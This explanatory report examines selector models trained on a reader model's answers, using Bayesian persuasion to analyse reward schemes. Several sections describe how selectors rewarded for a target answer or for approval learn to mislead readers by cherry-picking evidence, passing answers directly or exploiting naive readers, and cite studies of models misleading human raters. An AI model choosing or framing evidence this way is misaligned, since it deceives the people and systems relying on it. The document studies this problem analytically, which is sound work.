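# When an AI learns to choose what another model reads: does it learn to persuade or to inform?

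## Selectors, readers and what it means to inform or persuade

Many AI systems that answer questions use two models in sequence. A selector picks, filters or rewrites text, and a reader answers from the text it receives. Both are usually language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of writing to predict which words come next, and can use this skill to answer questions and follow instructions.

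The usual reason for the split is that a language model on its own has only what its training text taught it, and that text stops at some date and leaves out private files. Retrieval-augmented generation fetches documents on the question and gives them to the model before it answers. The basic system fetches once, by a fixed procedure. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the documents can be irrelevant or noisy, and that language models often fail to make full use of the good ones. Developers have therefore begun to train the selector, and the obvious training signal is how the reader's answers turn out. The selector is then rewarded for the text's effect on the reader, which can come from good evidence but also from other things.

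### A question, a pool and three passages

Suppose a shopper asks an online store's assistant whether a cordless vacuum cleaner runs for half an hour on one charge. The store has a pool of twelve customer reviews that mention the battery. Eight reviewers report that it died early and four that it lasted. The selector chooses three reviews from the pool, and these are the context. The reader sees only the context and answers yes or no.

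Research systems work in much the same way. In *Context-Picker* (2025), the selector receives a question and a numbered list of candidate passages, and returns the numbers of the passages to keep, with a short rationale. *Preview-Guided Memory* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cuts a long document into chunks, and in one worked case its selector sends 7 of 23 chunks to the reader.

The context's effect on the reader is easiest to follow as a change in belief, meaning the probability the reader gives to an answer. The prior is the reader's belief before it sees the context, the posterior is its belief afterwards, and Bayes's rule connects the two. Suppose the reader starts at 50 per cent for "yes", and seven in ten reviewers would report a lasting battery if the battery were good, but only three in ten if it were poor. Each favourable review then multiplies the odds of "yes" by 7/3, and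 each complaint divides them by 7/3.

| What the reader sees | Belief that the battery lasts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| All twelve reviews | 3% |
| Two complaints, one favourable review | 30% |
| Three complaints | 7% |
| Three favourable reviews | 93% |

The last three rows assume a selection-naive reader, which takes each review at face value and ignores how the three were chosen. A language model does not do this calculation, but researchers can get a rough counterpart of the posterior, either by reading the probability the model assigns to each answer or by asking it for a number.

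### Sender, signal and receiver

Economists have a model of this arrangement. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a sender controls what a receiver learns about the state of the world, and the receiver then acts. In the paper's running example, the receiver is a judge who gets a payoff of 1 for convicting a guilty defendant or acquitting an innocent one, and 0 otherwise. The sender is a prosecutor who gets 1 for any conviction. Each party has its own payoff function, but the model does not require the two to conflict. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) notes that in some applications the sender is a social planner whose payoff is everyone's welfare.

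The selector corresponds to the sender, the context to the message, and the reader to the receiver. The judge's payoff becomes reader welfare, which is how well the reader achieves its own goal. In question answering, this is the share of questions it gets right. The prosecutor's payoff becomes the selector's reward.

The word "signal" needs some care, because in this literature it does not mean the message. Kamenica uses it for the rule that fixes how likely each message is in each state of the world. "Signalling policy" is a clearer name for that rule. A selector's signalling policy is whatever turns a question and a pool into a context. (The economic model also assumes that the sender fixes the policy before learning the facts and that the receiver knows it, which economists call commitment.)

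The "state of the world" here is the content of the pool of twelve reviews, because the selector has no access to the truth about the battery. Kamenica and Gentzkow define the state in a similar way. Since no prosecutor can discover the whole truth, they take the state to be the result of the most informative investigation that the sender could carry out. Under this definition, a selector that picks three of the twelve reviews is deciding how much of the pool's content to obscure.

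### Informing, misleading and persuading

A context informs if it moves the reader's belief towards what the whole pool supports, and misleads if it moves the belief away. For the vacuum cleaner, the whole pool supports a belief of 3 per cent. Two complaints and one favourable review take the reader from 50 to 30 per cent, so that context informs. Three favourable reviews take the reader to 93 per cent, so that context misleads, although all three may be honest reports by real customers. Passing on true documents that together misrepresent the pool is cherry-picking. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) draws on long-standing work in philosophy to separate lying, which typically involves saying something the speaker does not believe, from deception, which can work by leaving things out.

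A selector can inform the reader without showing a fair sample. Three complaints and no praise bring the reader's belief to 7 per cent. That is closer to the 3 per cent that the whole pool would produce than the reader would get from three reviews in the pool's proportions, because three such reviews are much weaker evidence than all twelve. A selector can also inform without giving evidence. If it wrote only "the answer is no" and the reader trusted it, the belief would move the right way, but the reader would have nothing to check. A context that gives the selector's own answer, openly or in code, is called answer passing, and it is a good reason to measure more than the direction of the belief.

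These definitions are close to one by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, which Fallis and Lewis examine and partly reject in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*. For Skyrms, a signal carries information if it changes the probabilities of states at all, and it misleads if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Fallis and Lewis think this definition counts too many signals as misleading. In one of their games, three states are equally likely, and the signal rules out one of the two false ones. The probability of the true state rises from 1/3 to 1/2, but so does that of the remaining false state, which makes the signal misleading on Skyrms's wording. It seems better to compare the belief as a whole with the yardstick. With a yes-or-no question the problem cannot arise, because one answer gains exactly as much probability as the other loses.

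Skyrms, however, measures against the true state rather than against the pool, as the definitions above do. The difference is usually small, but it becomes large when an outsider has planted false documents in the pool (known as poisoning). A context can then represent the pool perfectly and still lead the reader away from the truth.

Persuading is different because it depends on why the selector chooses a text, not on where the reader's belief ends up. A selector persuades if it chooses text for its effect on the answer, whatever the text supports. The selector need not intend this. Fallis and Lewis give the example of fireflies and butterflies, which have evolved to mislead predators or prey without having any view of what the other animal believes. On the account they defend, a signal is deceptive rather than accidentally misleading when some mechanism, such as natural selection, sustains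 it because the sender benefits from misleading the receiver. Reward plays the same role in training, since it makes the choices that earned it more frequent.

A few variations on the vacuum cleaner show that the verbs come apart.

- A selector that draws three reviews at random will pass on three favourable ones once in 55 draws. That context misleads, but the selector has not persuaded anyone. It was bad luck.
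- A rival manufacturer runs the selector and rewards it for every "no". It learns to pass on three complaints. The selector persuades, and the context informs, in fact better than the proportionate one.
- The vacuum cleaner's own maker runs the selector and rewards it for every "yes". The same method now yields three favourable reviews. The selector persuades and the context misleads.

So persuasion can include informing, and economists use the word that way. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, define a persuasive communication as a message from a sender with at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour, and they include both the informative and the non-informative sides of the message. They also describe an old disagreement about whether such messages do harm. Walter Lippmann, writing in 1922, saw citizens as largely at the mercy of powerful persuaders.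 George Stigler and Lester Telser argued in the 1960s that advertising can make markets work better when buyers know little. On that view, a sender's ulterior motive is no more worrying than the ordinary profit motive. The vacuum cleaner example suggests how both sides can be right about different senders, since the rival and the maker use the same method and only the pool determines which of them informs.

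### Three ways to reward a selector

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it tries. The score is a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring choices more likely. Most rewards that depend on the reader's answer, or on someone's opinion of that answer, fall into three kinds.

An **accuracy reward** scores the selector on whether the reader's answer matches a known correct answer. *s3* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses one. Its selector searches an encyclopaedia over several rounds and keeps the documents it marks as useful. The reader is frozen, meaning its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) stay the same while the selector trains. The reward is the reader's accuracy with the selected documents minus its accuracy with the three documents that a plain search returns. The selector trains only on questions that the reader gets wrong after the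 plain search, so the subtracted term is always zero and the reward depends only on whether the reader's answer with the selected documents is right.

A **target reward** goes to the selector when the reader gives one answer fixed in advance, whether or not that answer is true. *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) studies this setup using exam questions about a passage, with one selector for each answer option. The selector for option *i* looks for the subset *E* of the passage's sentences that maximizes *p*(*i* | *E*, question, options), the probability that the reader, which the paper calls the judge, assigns to that option. In one of the paper's two sets of exams, each question has four options and only one is correct, so three of the four selectors try to make the reader choose a wrong answer, using only sentences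 from the passage.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, put the same idea in terms of belief. They use historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. One model plays the prosecutor and argues from a fixed list of evidence, while another plays a juror and reports its probability of convicting. The prosecutor's reward is essentially the juror's final probability minus the initial one. Because the prosecutor writes its own prose, it can invent evidence, which a selector that only copies out passages can't do.

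An **approval reward** scores the selector by the rating of a judge or user who does not see the whole pool. The best-developed account of what is wrong with such ratings is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). The paper studies models that answer questions and write programs, not selectors, but its account carries over. It distinguishes whether an output is correct, whether a person in a hurry rates it as correct, and the score from an automatic stand-in for that person, which is what training uses. In the question-answering task, evaluators had three minutes and a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments. Hardly anyone can read that much in the time, so in practice they judged from the part they managed to look at.

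A reward can also score the text directly. *Context-Picker* scores a selection by how much of a predetermined set of key passages it covers, with deductions for redundancy, and Liang and colleagues add a similar coverage term to a reward for correct answers. Accuracy, target and approval rewards depend only on the text's effect on the reader or a judge, so any selector trained on one of them alone is under some pressure to persuade in the sense defined above. Whether the text with the highest reward also informs depends on which effect is rewarded and on the mistakes of whoever reads the text.

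Selection-naivety is one such mistake, and its size can be calculated by comparing the naive reader with one who accounts for selection. Suppose the second reader knows that there are twelve reviews and that the selector passes on three favourable ones whenever there are at least three. A good battery would almost certainly get that many, but a poor one would too about 75 per cent of the time, so the three reviews are weak evidence that the battery is good. This reader's belief that it is good rises from 50 to only 57 per cent, whereas the naive reader's rose to 93.

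Wording is another source of error. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) adds "framing" to the economic model, meaning a message that can shift the receiver's belief in ways that Bayes's rule does not justify. Some readers also lose information they have already read. Liang and colleagues give an example in which an earlier system, MemAgent, was asked for the birth date of the author whose novel became the film *Here We Go Round the Mulberry Bush*. MemAgent read all 23 chunks in order while keeping short notes. It recorded a man's birth date at chunk 11 but dropped it at chunk 16, while reading about the nursery rhyme of the same name. Chunk 22 was the first to identify him as the novel's author.

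With an accuracy reward, the selector's reward and reader welfare rise and fall together on the training questions, so the selector gains nothing by leading the reader to a wrong answer. But the context that earns the most reward is the one that leads this particular reader, with its faults, to the right answer. If the reader says "no" only when its belief in "yes" is below 10 per cent, and "no" is correct, three complaints earn the reward and three reviews chosen in proportion to the full set do not. With a target reward, the reader's faults help the selector whether or not the target is true, and the vacuum cleaner's maker gains the difference between 57 and 93 per cent from a naive reader. With an approval reward, what the judge cannot see also matters. A judge who sees three glowing reviews and a confident "yes" cannot tell that eight of the nine missing reviews are complaints.

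## How a selector is trained on the reader's answers

Accuracy, target and approval rewards all use the same training loop. For each question, the selector tries several contexts and the reader answers from each one. A scorer grades the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the selector's weights to make contexts that led to high-scoring answers more likely. A developer can switch between these rewards by changing only the scoring.

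### One training step

In the earlier vacuum cleaner example, there are eight complaints and four favourable reviews, the correct answer is "no", and the reader answers "no" only when its belief in a lasting battery is below 10 per cent. This time, the selector is allowed to write its own note instead of copying reviews. It produces four contexts, which differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random.

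| Context | Reader's answer | Accuracy reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three complaints | No | 1 | +1 |
| Two complaints, one favourable review | Yes | 0 | −1 |
| Three favourable reviews | Yes | 0 | −1 |
| A note: "The battery does not last." | No | 1 | +1 |

The last column comes from group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that many of these systems use. It compares each context with the others in its group:

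advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The average score and the standard deviation are both 0.5 here, so the advantages are +1 and −1. GRPO then makes the words of the contexts with a positive advantage more probable and the words of the others less probable. A rare success changes these probabilities more. If only the context with the three complaints had earned the reward, its advantage would have been about +1.7 and that of the other three contexts about −0.6. If all four contexts earn the same score, every advantage is zero, so questions that are always or never answered correctly are useless for training.

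GRPO also limits how far one training step can go. It divides a context's probability under the new weights by its probability under the old ones, and once that ratio passes a ceiling, raising it further earns no more credit. With a ceiling of 1.2, for example, raising a context's probability from 10 per cent earns no extra credit beyond 12 per cent. In practice, GRPO usually calculates the ratio for each word fragment. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), has the same ceiling but trains a second network to predict the score, whereas GRPO uses the group's average. Lin and colleagues note that this second network often doubles the memory needed.

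Training the selector requires only the reader's answers, not access to its weights, so the reader can be a commercial model that the developer uses over the internet.

The table also shows that the score carries little information. Two complaints and one favourable review inform the reader, yet they get the same −1 as three favourable reviews, which mislead it. The note contains no evidence but gets the same +1 as three complaints. If the manufacturer ran this step and rewarded "yes", every sign in the last column would flip.

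### s3: searching, selecting and stopping

The selector in s3 decides what to search for as well as which documents to keep. Jiang and colleagues start each run with a search on the question itself. In every later round, the selector writes a new query, lists up to three documents to keep from the results, and states whether it has enough. In their main configuration, each search returns eight documents and the selector has three rounds. The reader then gets the question and the kept documents, with an instruction to answer directly.

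In one of their examples, the question is what year a film came out about the inventor of a type of solar house built from materials such as earth-packed tyres. The first search returns articles on the Earthship, its architect Mike Reynolds, and Don Stephens, who worked on similar designs. None of them gives a year for a film. The selector marks the search as incomplete and searches instead for a film about the inventor of the Earthship. This returns *Garbage Warrior*, a 2007 film. The selector keeps two documents on it and stops, and the reader answers "2007". Given the plain search results, the same reader had replied that they didn't mention the year.

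Jiang and colleagues call their reward, the gain in accuracy over plain search, "Gain Beyond RAG" (retrieval-augmented generation). For this run, the reward is 1. The final context also included the article on Don Stephens, which was useless but did not change the answer, so it did not lower the selector's reward.

To measure accuracy, the scorer first checks whether an accepted answer appears word for word in the reader's response. If not, it uses a language model to check whether the response contains one. On 1,000 responses labelled by people, this method recognized 96.4 per cent of the answers marked correct, while a test for an exact match recognized only 15.8 per cent. The word-for-word check can accept a wrong answer, because "not true" contains "true". Jiang and colleagues therefore removed all yes-or-no questions from the training data, which would exclude the one about the vacuum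 cleaner.

The question set started with 169,615 questions from two public collections, and filtering left 70,286. Training used PPO for 20 steps of 120 questions each, or about 2,400 examples, and took under two hours on five graphics processors. Search-R1, an earlier system that trains a single model to search and answer, used about 170,000 examples and took 63 hours.

With Claude 3 Haiku as the reader, s3 averaged 58.9 per cent accuracy over six general question sets, against 51.1 per cent for plain search. The same reader scored 57.8 per cent with documents found by Search-R1, s3's closest rival, so s3's advantage over Search-R1 is mostly that it needs fewer resources to train. On five sets of medical questions, a subject absent from the training data, s3 scored 76.6 per cent and plain search 74.6 per cent.

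Two further results bear on whether the selector had learned to persuade. During training, the reader was a 14-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5. If s3 had exploited quirks of that model, its gain over plain search should have been largest with that model. The gain was 7.0 points, compared with 7.6 for a smaller Qwen2.5 and 7.8 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the second result, a version of s3 that passes on everything it finds did worse than the selecting version on four of the six question sets and better on two, and the averages differ by less than half a point. The main effect of selection was to make the reader's input 2.6 to 4.2 times shorter. Most of s3's gain thus seems to come from finding documents, and the selector had little to gain by withholding any.

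### Advisor Models: advice for a closed model

A selector can also write the whole context itself. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small open model to write advice on each task for a larger closed model, which then does the work. Training uses GRPO with eight pieces of advice per task. In the simplest version, the advisor has no pool of documents to represent, so what it can tell the reader comes from its own weights, which training changes according to the scores.

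The clearest example is a review-writing task with five named users. Each prefers a certain length, which appears in neither model's instructions. A review scores 1 if it is exactly that length, and less the further it is from it. Matei wants ten words. Before training, the advisor invented a preference for detailed analysis and recommended 500 to 600 words on *Frankenstein*. After training, it recommended 8 to 10 words and added an example: "Frankenstein is a well-crafted horror book that is easy to read." Alex wants 1,000 words, and the advice for a review of *Titanic* changed from "3-4 sentence" to "1000-word". The average score rose to 0.94.

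The advice in Matei's example is a finished eleven-word review. Under the scoring formula, a reader that copied it would score 0.91, so the advice comes close to passing the reader the answer. The trained advice also still includes explanations based on preferences that nobody had supplied, such as Alex's preference for "detailed analysis". Training had no reason to correct these explanations because only length affected the score.

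In a software task, the advisor earned a higher reward when the reader repaired a fault in fewer steps. For one fault involving a property called "statistics", the untrained advisor wrote a four-part plan with sample code. The trained advisor told the reader to look at how the property was implemented and gave one command to search the code for that word.

Asawa and colleagues then gave the trained advisors to readers that had played no part in the training.

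| Task and measure | Reader | Alone | With trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations, % correct | GPT-4.1 mini (training reader) | 64.8 | 76.8 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | 85.6 |
| Translation from Kalamang, similarity to a reference (0–100) | GPT-4o mini (training reader) | 33.1 | 45.8 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Software repairs, average steps (fewer is better) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (training reader) | 19.1 | 14.4 |
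| | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
| | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |

Every new reader in the table improved. Asawa and colleagues write that an advisor naturally helps its training reader most, and this holds for translation. On the tax questions, however, GPT-5.2 gained more than the model the advisor had trained with, although the test has only 25 questions, so the size of that gain is uncertain. Advice that works on models from three companies is unlikely to be a code that only the training reader understands, but it could still be a plainly worded answer that any capable reader can use.

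The tax task also shows how readily a reader follows advice. The reader first attempts the calculation alone, then revises it after receiving the advice. With an untrained advisor, its accuracy fell from 64.8 to 52.0 per cent because it gave up correct answers to follow bad advice. Training made this influence useful by rewarding correct tax calculations, but an advisor trained on a different reward would have had the same influence over the reader.

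### Context managers and memory writers

Selectors trained on a reader's output predate these systems. In 2019, Perez and colleagues trained selectors on a reader's probabilities. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares its work with two systems from 2023 and 2024 that used reinforcement learning inside a fixed sequence of retrieving and answering. More recent selectors act many times during one task and can rewrite what the reader has already seen.

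*Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Yi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model, the manager, to edit the message history of an agent, a second model that carries out a task over many steps and is not itself trained. Before each of the agent's steps, the manager can delete, merge or rewrite any message. Its main reward is the quality of the agent's final answer. It also receives penalties for overlong contexts and repeated actions and, on web searches, a bonus when the agent finds a document known to be relevant. Average accuracy on a set of difficult web searches rose from 24.2 to 33.6 per cent across four agents.

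Yi and colleagues trained a separate manager for each of four agents. The reward and tasks were the same, but the managers learned to keep quite different amounts of context, depending on what each agent could handle. The manager for DeepSeek-V3, the weakest agent without help, cut the context to about 1,900 tokens on average, while the manager for GLM-4.5-Air, the strongest, left about 7,000. The managers still transferred fairly well to other agents, and in 23 of 28 new pairings the agent did better than with no manager. However, GLM-4.5-Air gained little from the other agents' managers because they removed too much.

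The manager can label the text it writes as coming from the system, the user or the agent itself. It also writes a short justification for every edit, which the software removes before the agent sees the result. This matters for the question of persuasion because the agent has no sign that anyone selected its context, or why, which makes it close to a selection-naive reader by design.

Memory writers do a similar job over longer periods. They read a conversation as it happens, store short records, and search them when a question arrives. *Uni-Mem* (Xia, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to store and retrieve records for a frozen reader, with a reward of 1 or 0 for the reader's answer. In its data, all questions come after the conversation, so the model has to decide what to store without knowing the questions. That makes it hard for the model to write an answer into the records,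 though it does see the question when it retrieves them.

A single run can contain hundreds of storing and searching operations, and one cannot tell from the final score alone which of them mattered. Xia and colleagues therefore alternate between training storage and training retrieval. To train storage, they skip the search and give the reader the records made from passages that annotators had marked as evidence. To train retrieval, they have all attempts in a group search the same memory, and they count a failure against the search only if that memory held enough information for a correct answer. Their system answered 88.8 per cent of questions correctly on LoCoMo, a test about long conversations, compared with 77.9 per cent for the best earlier system they tested.

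Other groups have approached the same problem differently. *Fine-Mem* (2026) adds questions about each piece of text as it comes in. *Memory-R2* (2026) reruns parts of a conversation from a shared memory to see which choices affected the result, and also trains the model that answers. Chen and colleagues reward each round of searching and summarizing by how much it improves a provisional answer, but all the roles in their system share one set of weights, so it has no separate selector in the strict sense. This kind of training is now a standard research method, particularly for memory.

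### What the answer score leaves out

The weakness in the worked example, that a context with no evidence can receive full reward, also appears in experiments. *Clearing the FoG* (2026) trains a model to answer questions by searching a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and measures how many of the supporting facts it retrieves. Reinforcement learning without a separate reward for evidence raised this coverage by only 2.3 and 1.6 percentage points on two test sets. The paper attributes this to the outcome reward, which the model receives in full once it reaches the answer, whatever it retrieved on the way. With the evidence reward added, coverage rose by about 8 points on each set. In this experiment one model both searches and answers, but a separate selector rewarded for accuracy has the same incentive.

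A reader can sometimes answer correctly without evidence because it learned the answer in training. Claude 3 Haiku answered 38.9 per cent of s3's general test questions correctly with no documents at all. When the reader gives the same correct answer whatever the context, good and bad contexts all score 1, so the selector is not trained to prefer the good ones. *AWM* (2026), which studies agents that take notes on long documents, checks separately whether the final answer is right and whether the notes alone would support it. A reward based only on the answer would be the same whether or not the notes supported it, but *AWM* gives no reward for a right answer that the notes do not support.

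The opposite error also occurs, when a good context fails because the reader uses it poorly. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, object that final-answer rewards do not isolate what the summary contributed. They train a summarizer for a frozen reasoning model, and reward it for keeping the model's next-word predictions after the summary close to its predictions after the full text. This is very close to this report's definition of informing, with the full text in place of the pool. On lists of 64 multiplications, the reasoning model got 72.9 per cent right with an untrained summarizer and 82.2 per cent with a trained one. The method needs no correct answers, but it needs a full text short enough for the reader to handle well, about 4,000 tokens in the main experiments.

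Direct measures of memory quality are still rare. *CMI-Mem* (2026), which rewards a memory writer both for answers and for the information it adds, lists this scarcity among its limitations.

Commercial practice is harder to judge because companies publish little about it. Two companies that have described a separately trained selector chose not to train it on the reader's answers. In *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2025) present a model that finds relevant code for the assistant in Windsurf, a programming tool. Its reward measures how much the files and lines it returns overlap with a labelled list. They had it return files and lines rather than summaries partly because a small, fast model's summary could reach a wrong conclusion and mislead the larger model.

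Chroma (2026), a search database company, released Context-1, a 20-billion-parameter search model that passes a ranked set of documents to a stronger model. Chroma did not score Context-1 by the stronger model's answers because either model could have caused a wrong answer, and because every attempt would have needed another model call.

Labelled lists solve that problem, but they reward relevance, and a relevant set can still be slanted. All twelve reviews of the vacuum cleaner's battery are relevant to the shopper's question, so choosing three favourable reviews would score the same as choosing three complaints.

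## Choosing a signalling policy in advance: Bayesian persuasion

As the vacuum cleaner example showed, a reader can guard against a slanted context if it knows how the selector chose the text. Economists usually assume that the receiver always has this knowledge. Their results show how much a sender can influence even a careful receiver, and include the best argument for expecting an accuracy reward to produce honest selection.

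### The model and its one constraint

Kamenica and Gentzkow build their model from a few parts. The state of the world ω takes one of finitely many values, and both parties start with the same prior μ₀ over these values. The receiver chooses an action *a* and gets *u*(*a*, ω), while the sender gets *v*(*a*, ω). Before learning the state, the sender picks a signalling policy π, where π(*s* | ω) is the probability of sending message *s* in state ω. The receiver sees both the policy and the message. It then updates its belief by Bayes's rule:

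μₛ(ω) = π(*s* | ω) μ₀(ω) ÷ *P*(*s*)

Here *P*(*s*) is the overall probability of message *s*. The receiver takes the action with the highest expected payoff under μₛ, and if two actions tie, it takes the one the sender prefers.

The sender can choose any policy it likes, but Bayes's rule limits what the policy can do to beliefs. Averaged over all the messages, the posterior must equal the prior:

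Σₛ *P*(*s*) μₛ = μ₀

If one message raises the receiver's belief in guilt, the sender must therefore send another message in other cases that lowers it. A sender that always reported "guilty" would not change the belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that every distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior results from some policy. The requirement that posteriors average to the prior is therefore the only limit that a Bayesian receiver's rationality places on the sender.

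### The prosecutor and the judge

In one example, a prosecutor wants convictions, a judge wants correct verdicts, and the prior probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to run, and must report the results honestly.

Take 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty. With no information, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is more likely innocent than guilty. With full information, the judge convicts the 30. To get more convictions, the prosecutor designs an investigation that returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for some number *x* of the innocent ones. The judge knows this and convicts on "guilty" only if at least half of those defendants are guilty:

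30 ÷ (30 + *x*) ≥ ½, so *x* ≤ 30

The best policy reports "guilty" for 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. A report of "guilty" raises the judge's belief to exactly 0.5, and a report of "innocent" lowers it to 0. The average belief is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, as the constraint requires.

| Policy | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 0 | 70 |
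| Prosecutor's best policy | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The judge convicts 60 defendants, knowing that only 30 of them are guilty and knowing why the prosecutor designed the investigation this way. The information adds 30 correct convictions and 30 wrong ones, so reader welfare stays at 70 per cent.

It does no harm either, because a judge who knows the policy can always ignore the report and acquit everyone. No policy can therefore make a Bayesian judge right less than 70 per cent of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in real life, those receivers are probably not fully rational.

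The prosecutor must also be honest about the other 40 defendants, because clearing them makes "guilty" believable for the rest. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the similar example of a car salesman who becomes more credible to other buyers by telling some that a car is wrong for them.

### When full disclosure is best, and when silence is

To find the best policy in general, let *v̂*(μ) be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief μ and acts on it. The best the sender can achieve from prior μ₀ is

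*V*(μ₀) = max Σₛ *P*(*s*) *v̂*(μₛ), subject to Σₛ *P*(*s*) μₛ = μ₀

With two states, the concave closure of *v̂* is the line a string would follow if stretched tightly over the top of a graph of *v̂* against the belief. The string's height at the prior is *V*(μ₀), and the nearest points on either side where it touches the graph are the beliefs that the best policy produces. For the prosecutor, *v̂* is 0 below a belief of 0.5 and 1 from there up. The string runs straight from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.5, so its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

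If *v̂* is convex, curving upwards like a bowl, the string touches the graph only at the two ends, where the receiver is certain, so full disclosure is best. If *v̂* is concave, like a dome, the string lies along the graph and the sender does best by revealing nothing.

Kamenica and Gentzkow apply this to a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician. The politician wants a policy that matches the facts, ω, which lies between 0 and 1. The lobbyist wants the policy to be αω + (1 − α)ω\*, where ω\* is a fixed position above 1 and α is the weight the lobbyist puts on the facts. The lobbyist does best with a study that reveals everything if α is above ½ and nothing if it is below. How far ω\* is above 1 makes no difference, since the lobbyist can't change the loss from that disagreement by changing the study.

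The same threshold applies to a mixed reward. Suppose the prosecutor earns *w* for a correct verdict plus 1 − *w* for any conviction. Convicting an innocent defendant then earns 1 − *w*, and acquitting one earns *w*. When *w* exceeds ½, the prosecutor prefers the correct verdict in every case, so full disclosure is best. A selector with a considerable bias in its reward could therefore still gain nothing from hiding evidence from a Bayesian reader, provided the reader knows the policy.

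Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, asked on the forum LessWrong in 2022 whether these results could help people learn from persuasive AI systems. Eric Neyman replied that developers choose the system's reward, so they can simply penalize it for withholding information. Neyman thought it much harder to get the system to report truthfully, which the Bayesian persuasion model assumes it does. That seems right for a selector that writes its own text, but withholding is most of the problem when the selector only copies out passages.

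### Why an accuracy reward favours full disclosure

With an accuracy reward, the selector and the reader want the same thing, so *v* = *u*. The selector's payoff at belief μ is then whatever the reader gets from its best action:

*v̂*(μ) = max over *a* of Σ_ω μ(ω) *u*(*a*, ω)

For any fixed action, the sum is a straight line in the belief. For example, convicting is correct with probability μ, and acquitting with probability 1 − μ. The reader chooses the action whose line is highest at its current belief, so *v̂* is the upper edge of these lines. That edge can only bend upwards, so *v̂* is convex, and full disclosure is optimal for any prior and any number of actions.

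Extra information cannot lower the reader's average payoff. Suppose it splits one belief into two. The reader can still take the action that was best before the split, and taking it in both cases would earn the same average payoff as before. Switching to a better action in either case can only raise that average.

When the prosecutor shares the judge's goal of correct verdicts, the judge's accuracy rises from 70 per cent with no information to 100 per cent with full disclosure. In the vacuum cleaner example, even the full pool of reviews doesn't show for certain whether the battery is good, so accuracy stays below 100 per cent. Across many such products, half of them with good batteries, a Bayesian reader is right 50 per cent of the time with no reviews, 78 per cent with three drawn at random, and 92 per cent with all twelve.

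Under this result, full disclosure is at least as good as any other policy, but other policies can be equally good. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can replace any policy with one that only recommends an action, without changing either party's payoff. Full disclosure therefore gives the selector no higher payoff than a bare recommendation, such as the earlier note that the battery does not last.

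The derivation also needs several assumptions:

- The selector and the reader have the same payoff, which target and approval rewards do not guarantee.
- The reader updates by Bayes's rule from a correct prior.
- The reader can take in the whole pool at no cost.
- The selector cannot invent text, and no outsider has planted any in the pool.
- There is only one selector.
- Training finds the best policy.
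- The reader knows the selector's policy.

Small errors in the prior can matter a good deal because, as *Information Design With Large Language Models* proves, the sender's payoff from a fixed signalling policy can jump when the receiver's prior changes slightly. For example, the prosecutor's policy leaves the judge exactly at the threshold for conviction, so a judge whose prior was 0.29 would acquit everyone.

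Knowing the selector's policy matters least under full disclosure. A reader that sees the whole pool has no missing documents to reason about, so it is correct to take each document at face value. The accuracy result can therefore hold even if the reader knows nothing about the selector, provided the whole pool fits into the context. If it doesn't fit, the reader has to interpret the selector's choice of documents, and the assumption that the reader knows the policy matters again.

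### Does training supply commitment?

*Information Bargaining* (2025) treats fixing the policy and telling the receiver about it as separate steps of commitment. Training a selector completes the first step, because its weights then determine how it will treat any pool before it sees one. The second step is missing because the reader gets a context with no description of the policy that produced it. The reader could not work out the policy from the selector's weights even if it had them.

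Kamenica and Gentzkow defend their assumption with cases where receivers can find out how a sender gathers or releases information. The US Supreme Court requires prosecutors to hand over material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals accept a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. The sender may conceal some results if its messages are verifiable, but the receiver must still know which investigation the sender ran. A language model that receives three reviews has no comparable record of how they were chosen.

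A frozen reader also cannot respond when the policy changes. Suppose a judge has learned, under the prosecutor's best policy, to convict whenever the prosecutor reports "guilty". A developer then freezes the judge and trains the prosecutor with GRPO. The prosecutor earns the reward only by reporting "guilty", even when the defendant is innocent, so training pushes it towards reporting "guilty" for all 100 defendants. The judge then convicts all 100, although only 30 are guilty.

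That is 40 points below what the judge could achieve by ignoring the prosecutor. In the economic model, honest reports of innocence help the prosecutor because they keep "guilty" credible. But GRPO compares reports on one defendant at a time, and the frozen judge reacts to "guilty" in the same way however often the prosecutor says it, so the score doesn't include the benefit of credibility.

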